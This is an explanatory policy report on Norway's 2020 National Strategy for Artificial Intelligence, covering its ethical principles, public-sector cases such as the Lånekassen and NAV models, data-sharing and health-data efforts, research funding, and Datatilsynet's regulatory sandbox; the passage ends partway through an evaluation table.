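# Norway's 2020 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence and the policy that followed

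## The strategy and its seven ethical principles

Norway's Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the country's first strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), in January 2020 under Erna Solberg's government. Nikolai Astrup, the minister of digitalisation, signed the foreword. The 66-page strategy defined AI, set priorities for data and research, promised a scheme for testing AI with guidance from the data protection authority, and adopted seven ethical principles from a European Union (EU) expert group. Norway is not an EU member, but it adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area (EEA), and the ministry took the EU's plans into account when writing the strategy.

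Astrup was new in his post when he announced work on the strategy on 8 February 2019, in a press release headed *Norwegian government to introduce a national strategy for artificial intelligence* (2019). He planned to finish within the year and asked companies, public bodies, universities and voluntary organisations for advice. Some of the pressure came from the EU, which wanted its members, as well as Norway and Switzerland, to have AI strategies by mid-2019, as the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public body that encourages debate about technology, pointed out. The board's director, Tore Tennøe, thought Norway "far behind other countries" but able to learn from them. He advised concentrating on health, public services, sustainable energy and clean oceans, where Norway had good data and large needs. The government eventually chose nearly the same areas: health, the seas, public administration,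 energy and mobility.

Abelia, an employers' association of about 2,300 knowledge and technology companies, also submitted written input, *Innspill til nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019), which has a chapter on ethics. Astrup met trade unions as well, and he published the written input online with an overview of most of his meetings.

The 2020 strategy covers the civilian sector, both private and public, but not defence. It has no end date because, according to the ministry, the field changes constantly. The ministry promised to evaluate and adjust the document "at appropriate intervals". The strategy is a statement of government policy, not an act of the Storting (the Norwegian parliament), so it creates no duties that a court could enforce. Astrup offered it as a framework that organisations could use. The National Audit Office of Norway reported in *The use of artificial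 intelligence in the central government* (2024) that the strategy contained 51 measures but no financial commitment.

### What counts as AI

The ministry defined AI systems as systems that act, physically or digitally, by interpreting and processing data to reach a given goal. It took this from the EU expert group's definition. The definition covers any system that does this, regardless of where the system's rules come from.

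The strategy's definition of AI includes some software that does not learn from data. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from example data. In a rule-based system, people write the rules themselves, such as "if the applicant studies full-time, then grant the full loan", and can combine thousands of them into decision trees. The ministry counted some rule-based systems as AI, depending on factors such as the complexity of the rules, but set no threshold. According to the ministry, every automated case-handling system then in use in Norwegian public administration was rule-based. If the definition had covered only machine learning, the ethical principles would therefore not have applied to the software that was already deciding people's cases.

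The strategy's definition of AI is so broad that counts based on it include very simple systems. The National Audit Office of Norway used the definition in its survey of government agencies and found that more than half of the AI systems they reported used only simple models. Some were little more than software bots, which may not qualify as AI under the EU's later AI Act.

### Trust as a competitive advantage

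The ministry conceded that neither Norway nor Europe could match the resources of the United States and China, which were also well ahead in consumer applications. It saw openings in certain industrial uses of AI and in AI that takes data protection and ethics seriously. It thought Norway had a head start in the second because Norwegians trust each other and their institutions. The Norwegian government's *Introduction and summary* lists public trust first among five reasons why the country was well placed to succeed.

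It is less clear how trust becomes an advantage. Foreign customers might prefer products from a country known for careful engineering. Or the benefit might be domestic, because people who trust a public agency let it hold their data and tolerate its experiments. Norway's decades-old registers make the domestic explanation more plausible. The ministry gave no evidence of foreign demand, and Astrup wrote only that leadership in trustworthy AI "may prove a key advantage". Relying on trust at home also carries a risk, since an agency that depends on it has more to lose if a system treats people badly. The ministry seems to have recognized this, and it turned to ethics to maintain and strengthen trust as AI spread.

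### The seven principles

The principles come from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission had set up and which published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, while the ministry was still drafting. The group started from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law. It called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and it derived seven principles from that. The Norwegian government took over all seven:

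1. Human autonomy and control. AI must strengthen people's freedoms and rights. Individuals must have the right not to be subject to automated processing when the resulting decision significantly affects them, and people must take part at every stage to check quality and give feedback.
2. Safety and technical robustness. Systems must behave as their makers intended, with as little risk of unexpected harm as possible. Their results must be accurate, reliable and reproducible.
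3. Privacy. Anyone who builds AI on personal data must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. Two of its demands matter most here: to collect no more data than the purpose requires, and to state that purpose at the time of collection.
4. Transparency. People and companies must be able to learn how a system reached a decision that affects them. They must also know when they are dealing with a machine.
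5. Inclusion, diversity and equal treatment. Developers should remove discriminatory bias while they collect the data, if they can, and set up checks that find and correct skewed decisions later.
6. Benefit to society and the environment. AI must do no damage to institutions, democracy or society at large.
7. Accountability. Organisations must have arrangements for answering for a system and its results, before and after they put it to use, and every system must be open to audit.

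The ministry was thinking mainly of systems that use data about people or affect people, but it considered the seven principles relevant to industrial AI as well.

The seven principles are strictly worded, and *Regjeringens KI-strategi* (Hafskjold, 2020), a set of slides presenting the strategy in March 2020, puts them all under a single "shall". In the measures at the end of the chapter, however, the government undertook only to "encourage" AI that rests on ethical principles. In 2020, the principles drew their force from existing law. The third largely refers to the GDPR. The fourth had partial support in the Public Administration Act, which obliges agencies to give reasons for decisions about individuals. The sixth had very little legal support, and the ministry gave developers no test for whether a system met it.

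The principles can conflict, and the ministry described some of these conflicts. Machine learning tends to improve with more data, but privacy law limits how much personal data developers can use. The ministry proposed starting with a relevant sample that is just large enough, and considering anonymous or synthetic data (artificial records with the same statistical features as real ones). Some deep-learning models, which pass data through many layers of calculation, cannot show why an input led to an output. The ministry suggested that another technique might be better where an explanation matters. Privacy and equal treatment are harder to reconcile, because a developer may need to know who belongs to an ethnic minority to check whether a model disadvantages that group.

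In such cases, the ministry said, developers should weigh the principles methodically, and they must give reasons for each trade-off and document it. If they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in its current form. People should have a way to report unjust effects, and developers should pay particular attention to vulnerable groups such as children. This procedure is sensible, but it lets the organisation that wants the system judge whether the trade-off is acceptable. The ministry expected supervisory authorities to oversee AI in their own fields, but it did not require anyone to send them the reasons for a trade-off.

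### The student loan checks of 2018

One of the ministry's examples shows how the principles apply in practice. The State Educational Loan Fund, Lånekassen, lends money to students and later turns part of the loan into a grant if the student has not been living with their parents. Some students give a false address. Lånekassen had run large yearly checks since 2015, and in 2018 it checked 25,000 students who said they had lived away from home. A machine-learning model picked 15,000 of them, and Lånekassen drew the other 10,000 at random as a control group. The model's selection was twice as effective as the random one at finding students who could not document the address they had given.

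Let *p* be the share of the random group who failed to produce documents. The random group yielded 10,000*p* cases and the model's group yielded 15,000 × 2*p*, or 30,000*p*. The total is 40,000*p*, 60 per cent more than a purely random check of the same size would have found. Lånekassen's *Årsrapport 2018* (2019), its annual report, instead compares the result with the year before, and reports the same number of discrepancies from nearly half as many checks. If students were equally honest in both years and Lånekassen counted in the same way, the old method must have done slightly worse than a random draw.

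Lånekassen did well on the second principle, robustness, because it tested its model against a control group, which many organisations never do. It could also claim some benefit to society, since fewer students had to send in papers and fewer wrote to ask about the checks.

The model also flagged some students wrongly. The ministry gave the ratio between the two groups but not *p* itself. Unless *p* was above 25 per cent, most of the 15,000 had their papers in order and only had the trouble of sending a lease or other proof, as everyone selected had to. It is worse for a student who did live away from home but cannot prove it, perhaps because she rented a room from a friend without a contract. NewsinEnglish.no reported in *State probes suspected student loan swindles*, about an earlier or later round of some 50,000 letters, that students who cannot document where they lived keep the whole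 debt. Such a student would count as a success for the model in the 2018 figures. The fault lies in the demand for documents, but by selecting who must meet it, the model concentrates the risk on people who resemble earlier offenders instead of spreading it evenly as a random draw would.

Equal treatment therefore requires more than a good overall hit rate. On its website, Lånekassen now lists age, credits completed, place of study and place of residence among the data for its current model, and names the distance between the parents' home and the place of study as one of the most important factors. Using distance is reasonable, since a student whose parents live near the campus has less reason to move out, but place of residence can also be a proxy for income or ethnic background. The random group made it possible to check whether, among students who had their papers in order, the model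 would have flagged some groups more often than others. The ministry's account contains no such comparison.

Transparency would mean telling students that a model had picked them for a check and why, and privacy would require a legal basis for using data from loan applications to predict who might be cheating. Accountability is awkward to apply, because students can appeal against a decision on their support, but being picked for a check hardly counts as one. Someone who objects only to the selection may therefore have nothing to appeal against.

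Lånekassen has since described a milder use, in which a model trained on the results of earlier checks helps it choose which students to remind to give the right address. It says that a reminder implies no suspicion, but acknowledges that selecting students this way is profiling under the GDPR. A wrongly flagged student now gets an unnecessary message, which shows how an agency can ease a conflict between principles by changing what it does with a prediction while leaving the model much the same.

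### Automated decisions and the right to refuse them

The model never decided whether anyone got a grant, but other software at Lånekassen did decide cases. In 2018, this software made about 1.1 million of nearly 1.4 million decisions without a caseworker, using rules that staff had programmed. Many of those decisions significantly affect a student's finances. Read literally, the first principle would let every applicant insist that a person make the decision.

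The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation wanted more automation of this kind. It wrote that regulations should make fully and partly automated case handling easier and should not contain "unnecessary discretionary provisions", since a computer can apply a fixed income limit but cannot easily apply a phrase such as "special circumstances". The ministry drew on a law commission that had proposed a new Public Administration Act in 2019. The commission argued that automation treats like cases alike and can help the worst-off in particular, because an agency can pay a benefit as soon as someone qualifies. Most members wanted the government to authorise full automation area by area, through regulations, but to require no such authorisation for decisions with little impact on the individual. The commission also wanted agencies to document the legal content of their automated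 systems and, as a rule, to publish it.

The GDPR allows significant automated decisions where national law authorises them and provides safeguards, which reduces the conflict between the two aims. The commission's proposal would fit within that exception. But the ministry stated the right in its first principle without mentioning any exception, and did not explain how to reconcile the right with the wish for automation.

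The role of discretion remains in dispute. Taking discretion out of the law moves judgement from the caseworker to whoever drafts the rule, and that person has never met the applicant whose situation fits no category. The ministry's partial answer was a mixed system, in which software handles ordinary cases and passes exceptional ones to staff. It set a higher bar for machine learning, requiring the algorithm's judgement to be at least as sound and trustworthy as the human discretion it replaces. An agency could avoid much of the conflict by automating approvals and leaving refusals to people, since few applicants object to a quick approval, but the ministry did not make this distinction.

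### The case for waiting, and the critics

The ministry preferred principles to new legislation because, it argued, regulating a technology at an early stage can have unintended consequences, disrupt the market and reduce the room for innovation. It added that the same technique often has good and bad uses. The methods used to make deep fakes (convincing forged images or recordings of real people) can also produce synthetic data that protects privacy, so banning the methods would have prevented both uses.

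The example supports a narrower conclusion than the ministry drew. It is a good argument against banning techniques, but not against most rules about how they are used, such as a duty on public agencies to test a model for discrimination before putting it into service. The ministry also did not consistently oppose binding rules. It promised transparency and accountability requirements for new public systems that contain AI, and it expected the European Commission to propose legislation in 2020 based on the same seven principles. The principles therefore look like a stopgap until EU law arrived.

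In the first official reaction, Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, welcomed the emphasis on privacy and looked forward to the trial scheme it was to run, according to MLex's *Norwegian data watchdog welcomes privacy safeguards in national AI strategy* (2020). Irgens and Krogh of Oslo Metropolitan University were much harsher later, after the government had promised a billion kroner for AI. In *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, they applauded the effort but feared that the government would spend the money within a strategy that had already failed. They also warned against giving too little weight to taking part in developing the technology.

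Vestlandsforsking (2023), a research institute in western Norway, recommended going beyond principles with a single standard for handling the risk of discrimination by AI, audits of public-sector AI projects, and national certification. These measures would add outside checks where the 2020 strategy relied on an agency's own judgement.

The best evidence on how well that judgement could put the principles into practice comes from the National Audit Office of Norway, which asked those responsible for AI systems in government what written guidelines they had used. More than 60 per cent of the organisational units had guidelines for data processing and for building in privacy, both areas covered by the GDPR. Fewer than half of those with systems that use personal data had any for bias testing. The auditors then examined four systems closely, at the tax administration, the labour inspectorate,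 the public pension fund and a hospital in Trondheim. None of the projects had analysed whether its system worked equally well for different groups of people. Staff assumed that treatment was equal because everyone went through the same calculation and a human made the final decision. The auditors disagreed because a skewed recommendation can also mislead a human decision-maker. They found little practical help for agencies that wanted to do better. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) had published general guidance in 2023, but there was still no common method for detecting bias.

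## Data sharing, language resources and research

The seven principles limit what organisations may do with data. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation also wanted organisations to have more data, and described data as a renewable resource. An agency that shares a dataset still has all of it, and the data can become more valuable when others combine it with other sources or apply skills the agency lacks.

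Preparing the data costs money, however. Abelia had warned the ministry in 2019 that the agency that cleans and publishes a dataset often doesn't benefit from it, so it puts its core tasks first. As an example of the benefits, Abelia cited Spacemaker, a Norwegian company that used open data from the national mapping authority to train software for planning building sites and had grown to more than 80 employees.

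### Who has to share what

Public bodies had no statutory duty to publish open data such as weather observations and traffic information. Instead, the government's Digitalisation Circular, a set of instructions to state agencies, has required them since 2012 to make data available in machine-readable form whenever they build or upgrade an IT system.

The "once only" rule was that citizens and companies should not have to give the same information to several public bodies. This requires agencies to share data, so they need to know what the others hold and what it means. The tax and welfare administrations, for instance, define income differently, and a system that mixed the two definitions could produce misleading results. Digdir and the Brønnøysund Register Centre, which runs several national registers, therefore set up a directory that describes each agency's data and the terms for sharing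 it.

Publicly funded research data had to be "as open as possible, and as closed as necessary". Keeping every dataset usable is expensive, so researchers themselves would decide which ones to archive.

Companies own their data and could largely do as they liked with it, within data protection law. The ministry set out four principles for them, inspired by a Dutch policy paper:

1. Voluntary sharing is preferable, particularly between parties that both have an interest in it.
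2. The authorities can help where companies see no value in sharing but the public would benefit.
3. The state may compel sharing if necessary, for example in the public interest.
4. Individuals and businesses must keep control of their own data, and sharing must protect privacy and business interests.

The ministry's best example of voluntary sharing was Diskos, a repository that the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate and the oil companies established in 1995. The companies store exploration data together but compete in interpreting it. Few industries have such a clear common interest, and the ministry admitted that voluntary sharing can be hard to achieve. It promised to consider data requirements in public contracts and licences, and to set up a resource centre to help agencies with the legal, technical and business sides of sharing.

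The centre opened in 2021 as part of Digdir, according to the government's status list, *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020 (per september 2024)* (Stortinget, 2024). By September 2024, the government had also appointed two expert groups on business data. Work on contracts and licences was unfinished, and the government was handling the question of compulsory data sharing as part of bringing the EU's Data Act into Norwegian law.

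The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, makes some data sharing compulsory. People and companies that use a connected product can demand the data it generates and have it passed on to another company. A fish farmer, for example, could have data from a feeding system sent to a rival supplier without the manufacturer's consent. Public bodies can also require data from companies in cases of exceptional need, such as an emergency. It is often unclear whose data a connected product generates, although the Norwegian principle that businesses should control "their own data" assumed otherwise. The EU gave much of the control to the user. These duties bind companies in Norway only once the law applies there through the EEA, but they leave much less room for a policy that starts from voluntary sharing.

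### One patient's data and the next patient's treatment

AI developers often want to use personal data that was collected for another purpose. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule forbids this if the new purpose is incompatible with the one stated when the data was collected, because people could not otherwise know what they were consenting to.

When people are asked for consent to use their data, some refuse or never answer, so the resulting dataset is usually incomplete and may be skewed. Norway avoids this with compulsory registers. However, an agency that collects data under a statute can generally use it only for purposes that a statute allows. The ministry wanted to give agencies more freedom to use such data for AI.

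The conflict was sharpest in health care. Researchers could obtain an exemption from the duty of confidentiality and use patient records to develop an AI tool. The GDPR favours this, since it does not treat research as incompatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. But some tools still need the earlier patients' data when a doctor uses them on a new patient. The purpose is then treatment, so the exemption no longer applies. Norwegian law gave no clear basis for using one patient's data to treat another without consent, so a hospital could be allowed to develop a tool but not to use it. Doctors have always used what they learned from earlier patients to treat new ones, but the law does not regulate their experience as it does records.

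The Storting amended the acts on health personnel and patient records on 7 June 2021 to make it easier to use health data for cooperation, learning and AI. According to the status list, this only partly fulfilled another promise, to use health data more actively in testing medicines and medical technology.

### Why the health analysis platform failed

The ministry had also promised a national platform where researchers could analyse data from many health registers. The Directorate of eHealth (Direktoratet for e-helse) planned to run it on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, with the data on servers in Norway. The directorate had just completed the procurement when the EU's Court of Justice gave its Schrems II judgment on 16 July 2020.

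Until then, European organisations could send personal data to the United States under an arrangement called Privacy Shield. The court ruled that it did not protect the data adequately. The Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) explained that organisations then had to find another legal basis and, where necessary, add safeguards that gave the data the same protection as in Europe. American intelligence services can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad, so using these companies' servers in Norway did not remove the problem.

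The government gave Schrems II as its reason for stopping the platform, but the directorate was more concerned about disclosing patient data to Microsoft, according to its *Programstyremøte 15. desember 2021* (Direktoratet for e-helse, 2021). It saw little legal risk that it would itself be responsible for an unlawful transfer to the United States. Microsoft's standard terms, however, let the company use customer data for its own "business operations", such as billing, fighting fraud and meeting legal obligations. A new agreement on transfers to the United States would not have solved this problem. The directorate had counted on technical safeguards to prevent disclosure, but they did not work as intended, and it could not always keep data encrypted with its own keys while researchers were analysing it.

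The directorate paused the work in December 2021, less than four months before the platform was due to receive sensitive data. It then considered a private cloud run by the state-owned health network, which it expected to cost considerably more. Direktoratet for e-helse's *Vurdering av alternative løsninger for dataplattform og analysetjenester* recommended proceeding with existing secure analysis services at the universities of Oslo and Bergen and at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. More than 60 organisations were already using the Oslo service. Direktoratet for e-helse's *Nasjonal e-helseportefølje februar 2023* (2023) records that the instructions to the directorate for 2023 were to wind up the platform.

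By then the platform had cost NOK 200 million, according to *200 millioner her og 200 millioner der* (Brean, 2023), an editorial in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association. Brean added that under the proposed prices researchers would have paid up to ten times as much for data as before. The platform might therefore have struggled to attract users even without its legal problems.

Some of the work survived. Researchers can apply for data from several registers with one form, and the registers can deliver the data straight to a secure university service. But the directorate had expected to take over decisions on applications once the data was on the platform. Without the platform, it could do so only if the rules changed, and in 2022 the registers were still making those decisions. The government has since brought the national health registers together under the Norwegian Institute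 of Public Health.

The EU's 2025 regulation on a European Health Data Space has the same aim but goes further, requiring holders of health data, including private companies, to make it available for research and certain other purposes. Public bodies will issue permits to use the data, and users will work with it in secure environments. Most of these duties apply from 2029. Norway's health authorities are planning for the regulation, which they expect to strengthen citizens' rights, according to Helsedirektoratet's *Status nasjonal e-helsestrategi Q2 2026* (2026). Applying it in Norway would largely end the preference for voluntary sharing of health data.

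### Texts for the language bank

AI that understands or produces Norwegian needs large amounts of Norwegian text and speech, including dialects and specialist vocabulary. The National Library collects such material in Språkbanken, its language bank, and makes it available to developers. The ministry believed that public agencies had far more useful text than they realised.

The company Max Manus had already used Språkbanken's resources to build Tuva, a dictation aid for people with permanent disabilities, and other developers can now use the dataset made for Tuva. The EU's machine translation service handles Norwegian partly because the foreign ministry's translators had spent years translating EEA texts into Norwegian.

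The government has since added to the Digitalisation Circular a recommendation that agencies deposit their texts in Språkbanken, and standard contract clauses that give agencies the rights to what their translators produce. Without those rights, agencies might have nothing to deposit. The status list marks both measures as followed up but gives no figures for how much text agencies have handed over. It uses that label generously, also applying it to a promise to continue working with the University of Oslo on plain legal language, although the agreement had ended in January 2024.

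The effect on language models is therefore hard to judge. In June 2026 the minister of research and higher education, Aasland (2026), said in the speech *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026* that the government was investing in Norwegian language models for the sake of "national sovereignty and control over our own data". In 2020 the main aim had been to let people use advanced services in their own language. Public texts can help with both aims, but they are mostly official prose, and a model needs other sources to learn dialects or everyday conversation.

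The Sami languages have gained less than Norwegian. The ministry called them particularly vulnerable and left Sami language data to a later white paper, which the government presented in May 2023. Aasland announced no Sami counterpart to the Norwegian models. Depositing public texts is also likely to help Sami less, since agencies write far less in Sami than in Norwegian.

### Research without a programme of its own

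The ministry reasoned that Norway was too small to be strong in every part of AI, so it planned to concentrate research on the government's priority areas, where the country already had an advantage. It would fund strong research groups through existing schemes, chiefly the centres of excellence and the centres for research-based innovation, which bring universities and companies together. Norway would also seek EU funding.

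Norway would also share computing power. Researchers could run many projects on local machines or commercial clouds, and larger ones on national computers. Some fields, such as astrophysics and marine research, needed more than the country had, and international centres could offer up to 100 times the national capacity. Norway already took part in EuroHPC, the European partnership for high-performance computing, and has stayed in it. It has since joined the EU's programmes for research (Horizon Europe) and digitalisation.

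The Research Council of Norway, which distributes public research grants, had no programme for AI. According to calculations from 2019, it gave almost NOK 400 million to AI, robotics and information management, apparently in a single year. From 2015 to 2019, the same fields received about NOK 1.3 billion, an average of NOK 260 million a year.

The ministry promised an initiative inspired by WASP, a Swedish programme for AI and autonomous systems funded by the Wallenberg foundation. WASP had SEK 3 billion to spend through 2026 and aimed to train at least 400 new PhDs. That sum covers many years, so it cannot be compared directly with Norway's NOK 400 million. WASP had the advantage of concentrating its money in one programme with a common plan for recruitment and training. In the status list, the ministry's promise counts as followed up because the government published a strategy in April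 2024 for increasing companies' investment in research, but that is very different from a Norwegian programme like WASP.

Several contributors had asked for more support for AI research before the 2020 strategy came out. The AI researcher Goodwin, in *Innspel til regjeringas arbeid med nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*, wanted dedicated money for basic research and a shorter path from idea to project. Abelia wanted special research centres for AI and more money for computing. The Norwegian Board of Technology complained in *Wanted knowledge promotion for AI* that the government's long-term research plan mentioned AI mainly as an example of digitalisation, while the European Commission wanted to increase its AI funding by €1.5 billion by 2020. The strategy included no financial commitment of its own.

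The government had a reasonable case for broad schemes, since AI projects could compete with others on merit and most centres for research-based innovation were already doing some AI work. Even without a special programme, the national AI research effort grew from NOK 2.1 billion in 2019 to NOK 2.7 billion in 2021, according to slides from the University of Bergen (2024). The Research Council accounted for about half of the increase. However, the growth had begun before the strategy, so only a limited part of it can be credited to the strategy.

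Broad funding schemes also leave the choice of topics largely to applicants. The ministry noted that projects combining good AI research with advanced applications had a strong chance of winning funds. That suits industry but helps basic research and research on AI's effects on society less.

### The AI billion

The next government did earmark money. On 7 September 2023, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and his research minister, Sandra Borch, announced NOK 1 billion for research on AI and digital security, according to TONO's *Copyright must be central to the government's research efforts in AI* (2023). The University of Bergen says the government promised "at least" that amount over the five years from 2024 to 2028, for work on social consequences, technology and innovation. That is about NOK 200 million a year, half of what the Research Council was already giving AI and related fields annually,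 based on the 2019 calculation.

Irgens and Krogh objected that the initiative did not seem focused on AI and that the government might be underestimating the cost. The Research Council's own expert group also had modest expectations, writing in *Første notat fra ekspertgruppe for KI-satsinga* that the billion alone could achieve only a limited amount, but that it could set a direction for other projects and policies to follow.

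The council's board decided to spend most of the money on four to six interdisciplinary centres, each lasting five years, within a limit of NOK 850 million, according to Forskningsrådet's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024). It received 50 applications and chose six centres, which Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment* describes:

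| Centre | Led from | What it studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Centre for the Empowerment of Human Learning | University of Bergen and NTNU | How people and AI can learn together, in schools and at work |
| Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI | University of Oslo | More accurate, interpretable and fair systems for policy, health and justice |
| Center for AI & Creativity | University of Oslo | How AI helps and challenges creative work, including copyright |
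| Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI | NTNU | AI for robots that works across different machines |
| Norwegian Centre for Sustainable, Risk-averse and Ethical AI | Simula, a research institute | Energy use, risk, robustness and ethics of AI models |
| Norwegian Centre on AI for Decisions | NTNU and the research institute SINTEF | Decision support based on sensor data from industry and infrastructure |

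Each centre can receive up to NOK 200 million over five years, or NOK 1.2 billion for all six, well above the board's original limit. By June 2026 Aasland put the allocation at NOK 1.3 billion, so Irgens and Krogh's warning about costs was roughly right.

The Research Council of Norway's *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)* required the centres to start between September and December 2025 and to finish by the end of November 2030, so as of December 2026 none has been running for more than fifteen months. Aasland spoke in June about the research groups and companies they had brought together and her expectations for the centres, but gave no research results.

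The broad schemes have continued alongside the centres. In 2025, more than 600 AI projects with funding from the council or the EU had planned spending of NOK 1 billion, according to the Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. If that sum covers one year, it is almost four times the centres' yearly average of NOK 260 million. The council has also used NOK 62 million of the AI billion for 30 PhD projects in companies and public agencies.

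Most of the new centres study questions that cut across industries, whereas the 2020 strategy prioritised Norway's strongest industries. Some of that industry focus remains, and NTNU's *AI for Ocean and Health* describes plans for a further NOK 100 million for a maritime AI centre. Computing policy has changed more. In 2020 the ministry was content to buy capacity abroad and saw large commercial clouds as a useful supplement. Aasland still wants close cooperation with allies, but she also wants Norway to store and process more of its data at home.

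## The regulatory sandbox at the data protection authority

An organisation with good data and research funding could still be unsure what the GDPR allowed it to build. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation therefore promised a regulatory sandbox at Datatilsynet, the data protection authority. In a regulatory sandbox, an organisation tries out a new technology within set limits and under a regulator's guidance or supervision. Datatilsynet launched its sandbox in the autumn of 2020, less than a year after the strategy came out.

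### Two meanings of one term

The ministry used the term in two senses. In transport, it meant a legal change that permits trials, usually in a limited area or for a limited time. An act in force since 2018 allows pilot projects with self-driving vehicles, and a 2019 act lets shipping companies apply to sail autonomous vessels in certain coastal waters. In finance, where the idea is best known, it meant close guidance and monitoring by a regulator. Regulators in several countries had let companies test a new service on a small number of customers for a short period. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, had set up its own scheme in December 2019.

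Datatilsynet's sandbox offered only guidance, which later limited what it could do for public agencies. The regulator could explain a legal obstacle and perhaps find a way around it, but it could not remove the obstacle, as a trial law can.

The ministry saw little sense in one sandbox for all AI, because AI systems have many different purposes and fall under many different laws and authorities. An authority that understands ships has little to offer a bank that wants to automate credit checks. The ministry preferred separate sandboxes, each run by whoever was best qualified to test the systems in question. It set four purposes for the one at Datatilsynet:

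1. Companies and agencies would understand the data protection rules better and bring AI systems into use sooner. Their systems could then serve as examples for others.
2. The authorities would learn about new technology, spot risks early and write better guidance.
3. The authorities and industry would find out which sectors needed standards of their own.
4. Individuals and society would benefit from new systems developed within responsible limits.

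The sandbox was modelled on one run by the Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection authority. That office had chosen ten organisations to receive free guidance and some assurance against enforcement action while they developed and tested their systems. One was Heathrow Airport, which wanted to know whether it could use facial recognition for check-in and bag drops. Paul and Åm (2025) report in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* that Datatilsynet had begun lobbying for a sandbox a few years before the strategy, partly after a trip to England. The ministry was therefore adopting a proposal from the regulator that would have to carry it out.

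### From application to final report

According to *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen 2023), applicants in the sandbox's first years went through a light round that showed whether their project was suitable, then a more thorough one in which they could sharpen it in discussion with Datatilsynet. The project had to use AI or otherwise concern it, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from the sandbox, and fall under Datatilsynet's authority. Datatilsynet also looked for questions that mattered to others and for points on which the law was truly uncertain, an approach one official described to Paul and Åm as "helping many by helping one".

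An internal committee interviewed every applicant. An outside group, which included the state agency Innovation Norway and the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, helped assess each project's benefit to society, and Datatilsynet's management made the final choice. Each participant then drew up a plan with Datatilsynet that set out what guidance it needed. They normally held three to five workshops over three to six months, and Datatilsynet's lawyers, technologists and social scientists took part as needed. The guidance was free, but participants had to let Datatilsynet publish both the plan and a final report.

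Datatilsynet could not exempt anyone from the law, and participants remained responsible for following it. Its advice was not binding. It did not approve products, and it had no test platform or other technical infrastructure to offer. It stated that it did not intend to take corrective action while a project was in the sandbox, but it kept all its enforcement powers.

### NAV and the length of sick leave

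In 2021, NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, became one of the first four participants. The law requires NAV to hold a meeting with the sick employee, the employer and usually the doctor by the 26th week of sick leave, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to call one, and it suspected it was holding too many. It had built a machine-learning model to predict how long each absence would last. A caseworker would see the prediction, along with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one, before deciding whether to call a meeting.

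In the project's final report, NAV (2022) distinguishes between using the model and developing it. The GDPR requires a legal basis for all processing of personal data, and a public agency usually needs support for it in national law. The more intrusive the processing, the clearer that law must be. Existing law could cover a caseworker's use of the model, because NAV would be processing data about a person whose case it had to decide anyway. To develop the model, however, NAV needed data about a great many people who were no longer on sick leave, including diagnoses, earlier absences and free text from sick notes. The statutes allowed NAV to gather information for deciding cases, but it was doubtful that they also covered training a model. Without a legal basis for development, NAV could not use the finished model either. Hospitals had the opposite problem, since they could be allowed to develop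 a tool but not to use it.

NAV eventually wanted to fully automate the decision on whether to call a meeting. An automated summons could break the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, because anyone called must attend and can, in the worst case, lose sickness benefit for staying away. An automated decision not to call a meeting might be allowed, because the person can still ask for one. However, not everyone on sick leave has the energy to ask, and the meeting is supposed to help them return to work.

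Privacy and fairness conflicted when NAV wanted to check the model for discrimination, because it needed to know who belonged to which group. NAV could more easily justify reusing information that the model already contained. But checking the results for groups such as carers or people with drug problems might mean adding sensitive data that had nothing to do with the decision. Using that data would need a new legal assessment, and people on sick leave would hardly expect it. Anonymous or synthetic data might help, but the participants did not explore this in depth.

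NAV also had to rank the model's possible errors, and it treated a missed meeting as worse than an unnecessary one, which fits a law that makes the meeting the general rule. Even a correct prediction could lead to the wrong decision. Many pregnant women, for instance, may have long absences for which a meeting is plainly pointless. NAV could measure how unevenly the model treated people, which was an advantage over caseworkers, whose uneven treatment stays hidden across thousands of daily decisions. But nobody in the project could say how much measured unfairness the law would tolerate.

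Datatilsynet and NAV concluded that NAV needed clear new legislation before it could develop the model further. NAV has since cited its experience in the sandbox as evidence that AI requires legislation in new areas. But three Datatilsynet officials interviewed by Paul and Åm in the autumn of 2024 were surprised that such a large and influential agency had apparently seen no follow-up.

NAV's difficulty was common. Datatilsynet also found the legal basis for training a model too weak in a project on pupils' learning data and in PrevBOT, a police project to detect the grooming of children in online chats. In such cases a trial law would have been more useful than guidance, although it would also have had to comply with the GDPR and human rights law. Norway already had an act that lets public bodies apply to depart from other laws for up to four years, and in 2020 the ministry had promised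 to consider whether this act gave enough room for testing AI.

Paul and Åm see a conflict of roles here, because a regulator that enforces data protection law had begun to treat that law as an obstacle to innovation. This objection seems too strong in NAV's case. Datatilsynet wanted the Storting to decide openly, after a public consultation, whether NAV could use old sick notes in this way, and it did not ask for weaker protection. The conflict over resources is harder to dismiss, since officials said they had to put off enforcement work to run the sandbox.

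### What the 2023 evaluation found

Datatilsynet hired the consultancy Agenda Kaupang, where Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen worked, to evaluate the sandbox. They read project documents and held 25 interviews or conversations: thirteen with outside experts and others, six with participants, four with the ministries that paid for the scheme and two with Datatilsynet. They also counted the applications:

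| Deadline | Applications | From private sector | From public sector | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
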